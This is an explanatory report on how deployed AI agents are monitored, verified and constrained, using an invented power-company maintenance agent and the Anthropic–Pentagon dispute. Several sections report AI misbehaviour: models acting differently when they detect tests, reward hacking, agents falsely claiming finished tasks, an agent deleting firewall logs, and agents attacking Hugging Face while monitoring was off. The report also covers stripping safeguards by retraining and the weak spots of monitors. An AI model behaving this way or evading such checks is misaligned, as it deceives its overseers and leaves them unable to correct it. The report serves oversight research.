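# Monitoring, verifying and constraining advanced AI after it is deployed in commercial and government systems

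## What deployment means and why testing before release is not enough

Companies and governments now run general-purpose AI models inside systems that other people depend on, such as a bank's customer service, a benefits office's case files or a power company's maintenance planning. A general-purpose model is software that has learned from very large amounts of data to do many tasks, such as writing text and computer code. Deployment means putting a system built on such a model into at least partial working use, as opposed to testing it. Developers do most of their safety testing before deployment, without real customers or live data. After deployment, people can still record what the system does, check which model it is running, test it again, limit its permissions, require a person's approval for some actions, shut it down, report its failures and inspect it under the law.

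### The model, the agent and the people around them

A model on its own takes in text or images and produces text or images. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take a series of actions without approval for each one. Each request an agent makes to another program, such as to read a file or change a record, is a tool call. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from six cyber-security agencies in five countries, describes the parts of an agent: the model, its tools, outside data sources, a memory, a planning workflow, and the privileges that determine which actions it can take. Somebody also has to give the agent a goal (one of the agencies' examples is "minimise downtime for this server") and set the conditions that trigger it.

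Different organisations usually supply these parts. The developer trains the model. The deployer is the company or agency that uses the system in its own operations. The host owns or rents the computers that run the model, and may be the developer, the deployer or a cloud company. The affected public includes patients, benefit claimants and electricity customers, most of whom have no contract with the developer and no way to look inside the system.

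The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) identifies two consequences of this arrangement. Developers know things about their models that nobody further down the chain knows, including what went wrong in internal tests. And because a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, one fault can appear in many deployers' systems at once.

### The maintenance agent

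Take an invented power company that uses an agent to plan the upkeep of its substations, lines and turbines. This maintenance agent has the following access:

- It can read sensor data copied from the equipment, the maintenance history, technical manuals, the stock list, the crews' rota and emails from suppliers.
- It can write work orders, the maintenance schedule and the equipment records, including the entry for whether a repair is finished.
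- It can order spare parts from suppliers and send crews or contractors to a site.

The agent can do damage even though it has no connection that would let it open a circuit breaker or change a turbine's speed. If it marks the wrong transformer as repaired, the faulty one stays in service and no crew comes to fix it.

Suppose the agent makes 20,000 tool calls a day and that 2 of them, on average, are harmful. Both figures are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and a real agent could do much better or much worse. At this rate, one call in 10,000 is harmful, or about 730 a year. Nothing in the log sets those calls apart, because an entry that closes the wrong repair looks like the thousands of entries that close the right one.

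The company has three kinds of control over this agent. Monitoring means measuring or recording what a deployed system does, for example with a program that counts the repairs the agent marks as finished without a technician's report. Verification means establishing that a claim about a deployed system is true, using evidence another party can check. If the company tells its regulator that the agent still runs the model version an outside laboratory examined in March, a signed record from the host's hardware might verify the claim, but the company's word does not. A constraint is a limit on what a system can do that doesn't depend on the model's compliance. For example, a purchasing system might reject every order above $5,000 from the agent's account. A written instruction to the model to spend no more than $5,000 is not a constraint, because the model may fail to follow it.

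A company can easily have one of these without the others. It could log all 20,000 calls and stop none of them.

### How many organisations use AI, and for what

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), based on a nationally representative survey of businesses, reports that 19.8% of American firms were using AI as of May 3, 2026, and 37% of those with at least 250 employees. A working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, as reported by TechInformed, puts the overall share at just over 21% for the second quarter. These figures are hard to compare with older ones because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked firms about AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about AI in any business function.

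McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure more than four times as high, reporting that 89% of respondents' organisations regularly use AI in at least one function. Both figures can be right. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and 36% of them work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The Census Bureau counts each firm equally, whether it is a two-person plumbing business or a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares a similar 18% of firms with the roughly 41% of individuals who reported using generative AI for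 work. Some of those people presumably use it without their employer counting it as adoption.

The McKinsey survey is the more useful of the two on agents because it has separate questions about them. Forty percent of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. "Scaling" means the stage after experiments and pilots, and these percentages don't show what the agents are allowed to do.

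Most of this use is in office work. IDM reports that 12% of all respondents say they are scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, compared with 3% in manufacturing. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* breaks down Census data by industry and shows the same pattern, with information, finance and professional services ahead of agriculture, transport and construction.

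Mistakes in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and signals, can have immediate effects. A valve that closes at the wrong moment acts at once, whereas a mistake in a draft report has no effect until somebody reads it. The distinction between office work and operational technology is less clear than the percentages suggest. The maintenance agent does office work, but crews climb pylons because of what it writes. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance says that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, but also advises organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the power company should arguably not have given its agent this much access.

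The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) officially counted 3,611 uses of AI at 56 US federal agencies for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611. The growth rate may be unreliable. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives an increase of 69%, and its percentages imply a 2024 total of about 2,130 rather than OMB's 1,757. According to FedScoop, NASA reported 425 uses, up roughly 2,260%, so it accounts for about a fifth of OMB's increase.

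The list is also incomplete. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify in bulk that they use certain off-the-shelf commercial products, unless a use is high-impact, and it exempts the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community even from that. Not everything on the list is a general-purpose model. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that 282 of the 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024 were generative, up from 32 a year earlier.

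Much of the federal use is routine, such as summarising documents, searching text and answering questions through chatbots. Other uses affect people more directly. Brookings found that 170 of the Justice Department's uses support law enforcement and 166 of those at the Department of Veterans Affairs support health and medical services. Agencies labelled 445 uses high-impact, meaning that the output is the principal basis for a decision or outcome. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the information about risk controls that OMB requires, so it is unclear whether the controls themselves exist.

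Canada published its first national register of federal AI uses in November 2025. The register covers more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, including some that officials are still only exploring (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The government's uses range from a staff chatbot to a program that screens air cargo for possible explosives before take-off (Government of Canada, *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027*).

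### What tests before release leave open

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the U.S. standards agency NIST that mainly catalogues the obstacles to monitoring, calls testing before release valuable but explains why it falls short. Results from these tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They add that many tests measure the intended ability badly, for instance because multiple-choice questions let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut.

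One source of the gap is chance. A model can give different outputs to the same input, so a test only samples its behaviour. Suppose the power company tries out its agent on 1,000 tool calls before putting it to work. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, and the calls are independent of one another, there is about a 90% chance that the trial turns up no harmful calls. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the company needs about 30,000 calls, or a day and a half of normal operation. A trial of that length is feasible, but the calculation holds only if somebody recognises the harmful call on sight and the trial resembles the real work.

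Testing before release often fails to show how a model will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

OpenAI has published a more direct measurement, from live use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a not-yet-released model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour in the replies. After release they counted again in real traffic. They looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and asked whether they could have predicted the direction of the change. With OpenAI's usual tests,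 which consist of prompts that had tripped up earlier models, the prediction was right 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. With the simulated conversations it was right 92% of the time. (This comparison covers only prohibited content, such as sexual material. Across all the kinds they tracked, the simulation got 84%.)

The simulation is an improvement, but it badly underestimated one behavior. "Calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning credit for a task through a shortcut), occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 in real use of GPT-5.4, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real surroundings, including the tools the model could call. This is a problem for anyone deploying an agent, because agents rely heavily on tools. The study also left out business customers' traffic, so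 we don't know how well the method would work for a power company.

An AI system's tools and data affect its behaviour even when the model stays the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points with the format of the test, and warns that testing a bare model gives a wrong picture of how safe it will be when deployed as an agent. The system's surroundings also keep changing after release. For example, if a supplier renumbers its parts catalogue, a maintenance agent with the same model and instructions may start ordering the wrong bearings. This is called drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results a poor guide.

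Finally, Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use. If a model's behaviour depends on that distinction, a good test result may not carry over to real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments on covert actions, in which models break a rule and hide it. Covert actions could become rarer when a model's written reasoning mentioned that the situation was a test, and more frequent when the experimenters removed such reasoning. The same paper cautions against treating the detection of a test and the change in behaviour as a single ability, because the two can vary partly independently. In one comparison, the best model was still worse than a simple human baseline at telling test transcripts from real ones.

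The problem may be smaller than it looks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested: the task and the surroundings. A task that by its nature looks like a test will also look like one in real use, so the test is still a fair guide to how the model will behave there. The test becomes a poorer guide when the surroundings reveal it, for instance when a company network has no history and no other users. To tell the two apart, the institute collected real tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code, a coding agent.

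Developers have begun to check whether models recognize when they are being tested. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer used a second model to search Beam's responses for statements that Beam was in a test, and compared how often these appeared in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar, except in tests that try to talk the model out of its safety rules. This is only limited reassurance because, as the developer warns, a model may detect a test without mentioning it in its responses.

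## Who can see and change a system in each form of deployment

The organisation that operates the computers a model runs on can usually read the model's traffic and stop the model. Everyone else depends on that organisation's cooperation. The power company has four ways to get a model for its maintenance agent. It can use one that the developer serves from the developer's own computers, or rent the same model from a cloud company. It can run a supplier's model inside a closed network that outsiders cannot reach. Or it can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's output.

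The agent might write identical work orders in all four cases, but if it began closing the wrong repairs, who could notice and who could correct it would depend on the case. The table shows the usual arrangement, though contracts change some of the entries. In a closed network, "customer" includes any contractor that runs the network for the customer.

| | Served by the developer | Resold by a cloud company | Closed or classified network | Open weights |
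|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Read the traffic** | Developer, as far as the contract allows; deployer | Cloud company, as far as the contract allows; deployer; developer in some products only | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| **Change the model** | Developer | Developer makes a new version, cloud company puts it into service | Developer makes a new version, customer decides whether to use it | Anyone with a copy |
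| **Refuse a user** | Developer; deployer | Cloud company; deployer; developer through its contract with the cloud company | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| **Install a fix** | Developer | Cloud company, using the developer's new version | Customer, using the developer's new version | Each holder, on its own copies |
| **Switch it off** | Developer, for everyone; deployer, for itself | Cloud company, for its customers; deployer, for itself | Customer | Each holder, for its own copies; nobody, for all of them |

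If a developer trains a model to refuse a certain task, the model will tend to refuse wherever it runs, until somebody retrains it.

### Served by the developer

When the developer serves the model, the maintenance agent sends each request over the internet to the developer's computers, which send back the answer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a case discussed below, describes what the developer Anthropic does in this arrangement. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, to follow human values and intentions, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. On the commercial version, it also runs safeguards that detect activity it considers harmful as it happens and sometimes intervene.

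A developer that can read the traffic doesn't necessarily do so. OpenAI, for instance, left business customers' traffic out of its study of simulated deployment. A developer may also promise not to keep a business customer's requests. If that customer reports a fault from three weeks ago, the developer has no record to check.

The developer changes the system in one place, so a correction or a mistake can reach every customer almost at once. The deployer has limited say in these changes. Developers often let customers stay on a named version for a while, but the developer decides when to retire it. If the developer refuses to serve the power company or goes out of business, the agent stops. The power company can also cut the connection from its own side at any time.

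### Resold through a cloud company

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out other companies' models alongside computing power. According to Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting models, Amazon keeps a copy of each developer's model in accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts. According to Microsoft's documentation from the same year, its OpenAI service had a similar separation, and Microsoft ran its own checks for abuse, which approved customers could ask it to turn off. In other products, the developer still runs the model and the cloud company handles only the account and the bill. Deployers therefore have to read each product's terms to find out who can see their traffic.

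If the developer has no access, the organisation that knows the model can't see the records, which another organisation holds. Suppose a new version of the model starts to misread a supplier's part numbers. The cloud company might have every request on file but no reason to check the part numbers. The developer might know from its tests that the version is weak on long codes, but it never sees the orders. The power company would find out when its crew received a bearing that didn't fit.

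Fixing a problem can also take several organisations. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the order, Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

An intermediary can also withdraw a model without asking its users or needing the developer's help. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, told them that its shared AI platform, USAi, would suspend all Anthropic models immediately. Agencies could also block the models themselves without Anthropic's help. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the leadership of the Department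 of Homeland Security gave instructions to block it at the firewall.

### Closed networks: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Inside a closed network the customer receives a copy of the model and runs it on computers that the developer cannot reach. The US military's use of Claude is an unusually well-documented example, because Anthropic and the Pentagon have spent much of 2026 fighting over it in court. (The administration now calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, and the court papers follow it.)

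American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. A program in Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court described the policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic would have learned of a breach by the Pentagon only from someone else.

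#### The limits in dispute

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. Better models would strengthen the argument about surveillance, though they could make the one about reliability obsolete.

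Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on February 24 that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of military work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the designation followed in early March.

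Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box under the control of a hostile party. He also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later explained that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits.

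A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative policy group, makes the Pentagon's case. He argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. This objection applies even if the supplier has no technical access, because a contract that forbids a use can be enough to make a planner hesitate.

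#### What Anthropic can do after delivery

The claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation depends on Anthropic having technical access, which it says it does not have. In April 2026, it told the federal appeals court in Washington that it has no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed its models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*.

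Judge Rita Lin, who heard the parallel case in California, came to the same view. In her order, she treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's role on the Pentagon's systems ends with supplying the model. Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. A deployed model also does not change by itself, and updating it requires training a new model to replace it completely. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before they approve it for operational use.

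Most of this comes from a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public sector business, so it is one party's account of itself. The Pentagon had strong reason to contradict the statement and had access to the systems, but produced no evidence against it.

This independence makes mistakes harder for the developer to discover and slower to fix. If Claude Gov makes a kind of mistake that Anthropic would recognise at once, Anthropic will not see it unless someone on the inside reports it. Suppose the power company ran its maintenance agent in a closed network, and the developer had a new version that would prevent all of the agent's harmful tool calls. If the company took 30 days to test and install it, the agent would make about 60 more harmful calls, at the assumed 2 a day. A developer serving the model itself might have avoided most of those, provided the new version worked as well as the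 developer believed.

The Pentagon changed its argument as the case went on. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that the department feared Anthropic might deliver a new version it had secretly "poisoned", and that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

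This argument is stronger on technical grounds. A customer can test a new version and decline it, but somebody who wanted to hide a fault would choose one that ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger. Lin noted that the Pentagon's record contained nothing about its own testing, or why that testing would miss such a fault. Her main answer was that the risk isn't specific to Anthropic, since many defence IT suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The risk of a deliberately faulty update therefore remains, but it applies equally to the suppliers replacing Anthropic.

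#### The rulings

On August 27, 2026, Lin granted Anthropic judgment on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The designation also failed to meet the statute behind it, Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin saw no such risk in a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. She pointed out that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon could still lawfully choose another supplier.

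The ruling had limited practical effect because the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and only the appeals court in Washington could review that decision. A week after the ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, but objects to the Pentagon using a law against sabotage to do so.

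The Washington court had already refused to suspend this designation while the case went on. It weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, 2026, the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority considered training Claude not to perform certain tasks to be manipulation, and held that the Act requires no bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said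 the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding words to mean something subversive or deceptive. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces terms the government dislikes.

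The two courts agree on more than their results suggest. The Washington majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive, but held that the statute it was applying didn't require one. The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, since Lin saw retaliation for speech and the majority saw a contract dispute. Their accounts of the technical facts are compatible. Anthropic has no live control over Claude on the Pentagon's systems, but before handing Claude over, it shaped what the model will and won't do.

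The majority's reading could affect the other forms of deployment more than closed networks. National Law Review points out that an ordinary software company could now count as a supply chain risk because it can push out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A developer that serves its own model can do both. If the government applied the Act that way, being able to install a safety fix quickly would count against a supplier.

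On October 13, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argue that the panel overlooked evidence of retaliation, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been moving to other suppliers. The move was about two-thirds complete by June, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

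### Open weights

Anthropic knows who has Claude Gov and can decide whether to supply the next version. A developer that publishes its model's parameters gives up both. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release. Users can also remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring. If the developer discovers a fault, it can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it has no list of the people running the old one and no way to make them stop. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer has to find the user before it can enforce the licence.

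Control over an open-weight model depends largely on who runs each copy. If the power company rents the model from a cloud company, the cloud company can still monitor that copy, shut it down or refuse to serve a customer. But a customer it refuses can download the same model and run it elsewhere.

#### How well safeguards survive retraining

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, and further training can undo this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that existing methods of this kind have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, where each step is one small adjustment of the model's parameters.

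They instead tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models were small by current standards, and they could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also suits knowledge that a developer can separate from the rest. It is harder to see what a developer would remove to stop a model from writing malicious code while leaving it good at ordinary programming.

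Claims that safeguards on open-weight models are durable need careful checking. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined published defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack could defeat some that had looked robust.

A developer can instead assume that the safeguards will fail and measure what the model could do without them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before its release, they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the level the company classed as "High" risk. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to publish gpt-oss. The test is somewhat reassuring about gpt-oss, but only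 because the model's abilities are limited, so a developer could not rely on this for a much stronger model.

#### The case for open weights

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) supports open-weight models partly because many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they cannot send to the supplier of a closed model. The power company might well be one of them. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, its sensor readings and maintenance records never have to leave the building. It can keep the version it has tested for as long as it likes, and no supplier can alter the model, raise the price or cut off the service. The company can also retrain the model on its own equipment manuals. Somebody else could remove the model's safeguards in much the same way, so it's hard to allow one and prevent the other.

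An open-weight model would remove much of the Pentagon's dispute over usage limits. Anthropic already could not interfere with Claude while it ran on a closed network, but the Pentagon still had to accept the restrictions that came with the model. With open weights, it could try to train such restrictions out. Open weights protect only against suppliers, however, and a government can still ban an open-weight model from its contractors' work, as the US government did with Claude.

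Open weights also let outside researchers test a model for as long as they like without the developer's permission, and examine its internal workings as well as its answers. This makes it possible, though not easy, to look for hidden faults of the kind the Pentagon said it feared. Nobody can read a model's billions of parameters like ordinary program code, and many developers who publish them don't release the training data. The power company probably employs no one who could do this work, so it would rely on researchers elsewhere to find a fault, and on its own staff to hear about it and replace the model.

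## Recording and monitoring what a system does

A deployer can find a harmful tool call only if a record of it exists and a person or program checks that record. Each action by the power company's maintenance agent leaves traces in up to five places, and different organisations may hold them.

### The records one action leaves

Suppose a technician emails to say she has replaced the cooling fan on transformer 14. The agent reads the email, looks through the open work orders and closes the one for transformer 41, whose fan is still broken. The table shows how this mistake appears in the records if the developer runs the model on its own computers.

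| Record | What it holds | Who holds it | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt** | The agent's instructions, the technician's email, the open work orders | Power company; developer, if the contract lets it keep a copy | The log has the instructions but not the documents the agent read |
| **Written reasoning** | The model's notes on which order to close | Developer | The company gets a summary or nothing |
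| **Tool call** | The request to close the order for transformer 41, with the time | Power company | The log leaves out the other program's reply |
| **Change in the target system** | The order going from open to closed | Power company, or the firm that runs its maintenance database | The database keeps only the new status, or credits the change to a shared account |
| **Effect in the world** | Transformer 41 running hot | The company's control room and crews | Nothing links the temperature to the tool call |

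The tool call matches the database, so comparing the two would not expose the mistake. It will be discovered only if somebody compares the technician's email with the database, or when transformer 41 overheats weeks later. Evidence from what happens to the equipment is the hardest to get in time. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who found that the correct answers needed to check a deployed system are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

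Deployers often lack the written reasoning too. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Davies and Bearman (2026) explain in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers are reluctant to share the raw text because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

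Even complete records can be hard to use. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance warns that agents' logs are large, repetitive and loosely structured, and that an agent's tools may act outside the area an organisation monitors. For example, when the maintenance agent orders a bearing, the company's log may end at its own purchasing system even though the order goes on to the supplier's. Running the agent again may not reproduce what it did, because the same prompt can lead to a different action, and investigators then have only what the company recorded at the time.

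The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own log. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records.

### Ways of checking the records

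The simplest check is a fixed rule, such as an alert whenever the agent closes a repair without a technician's report on the same transformer. This rule would catch the mistake with transformer 41, because it compares two records that should agree. However, somebody has to think of a mistake before they can write a rule to catch it.

Rules that search for suspicious patterns can do much worse. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that reads an agent's existing records without calling another model, and withholds the agent's answer if it finds a problem. On tasks where 56% of answers were wrong, 85% of the answers withheld by one layer of the monitor were wrong. For another layer, the figure was only 24%, worse than withholding answers at random, partly because that layer's pattern for numbers also matched list numbering and parts of dates. The paper describes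 the monitor as a lightweight filter for a single type of failure, errors in carrying out tool calls.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a stricter rule. A program uses the tool results the agent received to recompute any total the agent reports, and checks that the agent made every tool call the task required. If the agent reports spending $4,200 on parts, the program adds up the orders.

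An anomaly detector learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it, so it needs no list of known mistakes. Dubey trains monitors only on healthy runs. They track the content of each step, the model's uncertainty about its words and details of its actions, which takes microseconds per step. This approach should suit failures that disrupt the usual pattern of work, such as an agent repeating the same failed request. It would probably miss an agent closing the wrong work order, because that looks like closing the right one. Dubey does not claim that the monitors detect invented results, because only 9 of 175 ordinary runs contained one and the study had set a minimum of 10 in advance.

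A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort records into categories. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a small one on a failure much like the maintenance agent's, in which an agent claims to have finished a task that it hasn't. The study ranked the agents' runs on simulated tasks by how suspicious they looked and flagged the top tenth. The classifier's flags included 72% of the false claims. The best general-purpose model asked to judge the runs found 13%, barely more than the 10% that flagging runs at random would find. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. The study concludes that neither method is precise enough, and that large improvements would probably require checking the agent's account against the system it acted on.

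That result is a reason for caution about a popular method, in which a second general-purpose model reads the transcript and judges it against written instructions. The method is attractive because a company can describe a new concern in a sentence instead of collecting thousands of examples. The second model can also judge a whole sequence of actions, which is useful because steps that look acceptable separately can together lead to results that nobody would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this happening during limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods.

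OpenAI paused access to this model and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence, can pause the session and alerts the user. It then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gave no detection or false-alarm rate for the replay, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less.

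Companies that want to see patterns of use without reading individual conversations can have a model summarise each one, leaving out personal details, and group similar summaries. Staff then see only the groups. Anthropic's tool Clio works this way. Its developers, whom Rao and colleagues cite, acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail, and say the tool cannot definitively show what users intended. The power company might learn from such groups that its agent often confuses similar equipment numbers, but it wouldn't be able to identify transformer 41 from them.

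People can also read a random sample of the records. This lets the company estimate how often things go wrong without relying on a monitor, but it usually misses rare mistakes. If staff read 200 of the agent's 20,000 calls each day, they would come across a harmful one about every 50 days, and they would still have to recognise it.

### What developers say they monitor

OpenAI has committed to unusually broad monitoring of live use. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began checking all external use in which the model calls tools, "with significant compute cost". The monitor looks for misalignment, which means behaviour that goes against what the user or developer wants, such as getting round a restriction or deceiving the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says a similar system covers the company's own use of Astra, including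 tests and training, and pages staff who can stop the work.

This kind of monitoring meets only some of the power company's needs. A monitor designed to detect misalignment might flag the maintenance agent disabling an approval check. It would be less likely to flag an accidental mix-up of transformers 14 and 41, and it couldn't detect whether the fan was turning.

The system card gives some idea of how often such a monitor raises flags. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have continued 54,218 past coding tasks by its staff. The monitor flagged 34 of the continuations (0.063%) as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, received 73 serious flags on the same tasks. The monitor also raised minor flags on 13.62% of Astra's tasks, so reviewing them all would mean checking about one task in seven. These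 figures count only what the monitor flagged in a simulation, and they do not show how much misbehaviour it missed.

A monitor also has to be running. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI later said its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but it was not on at the time. A deployer could make the same mistake by monitoring its main agent and forgetting the copy that a team set up for a trial.

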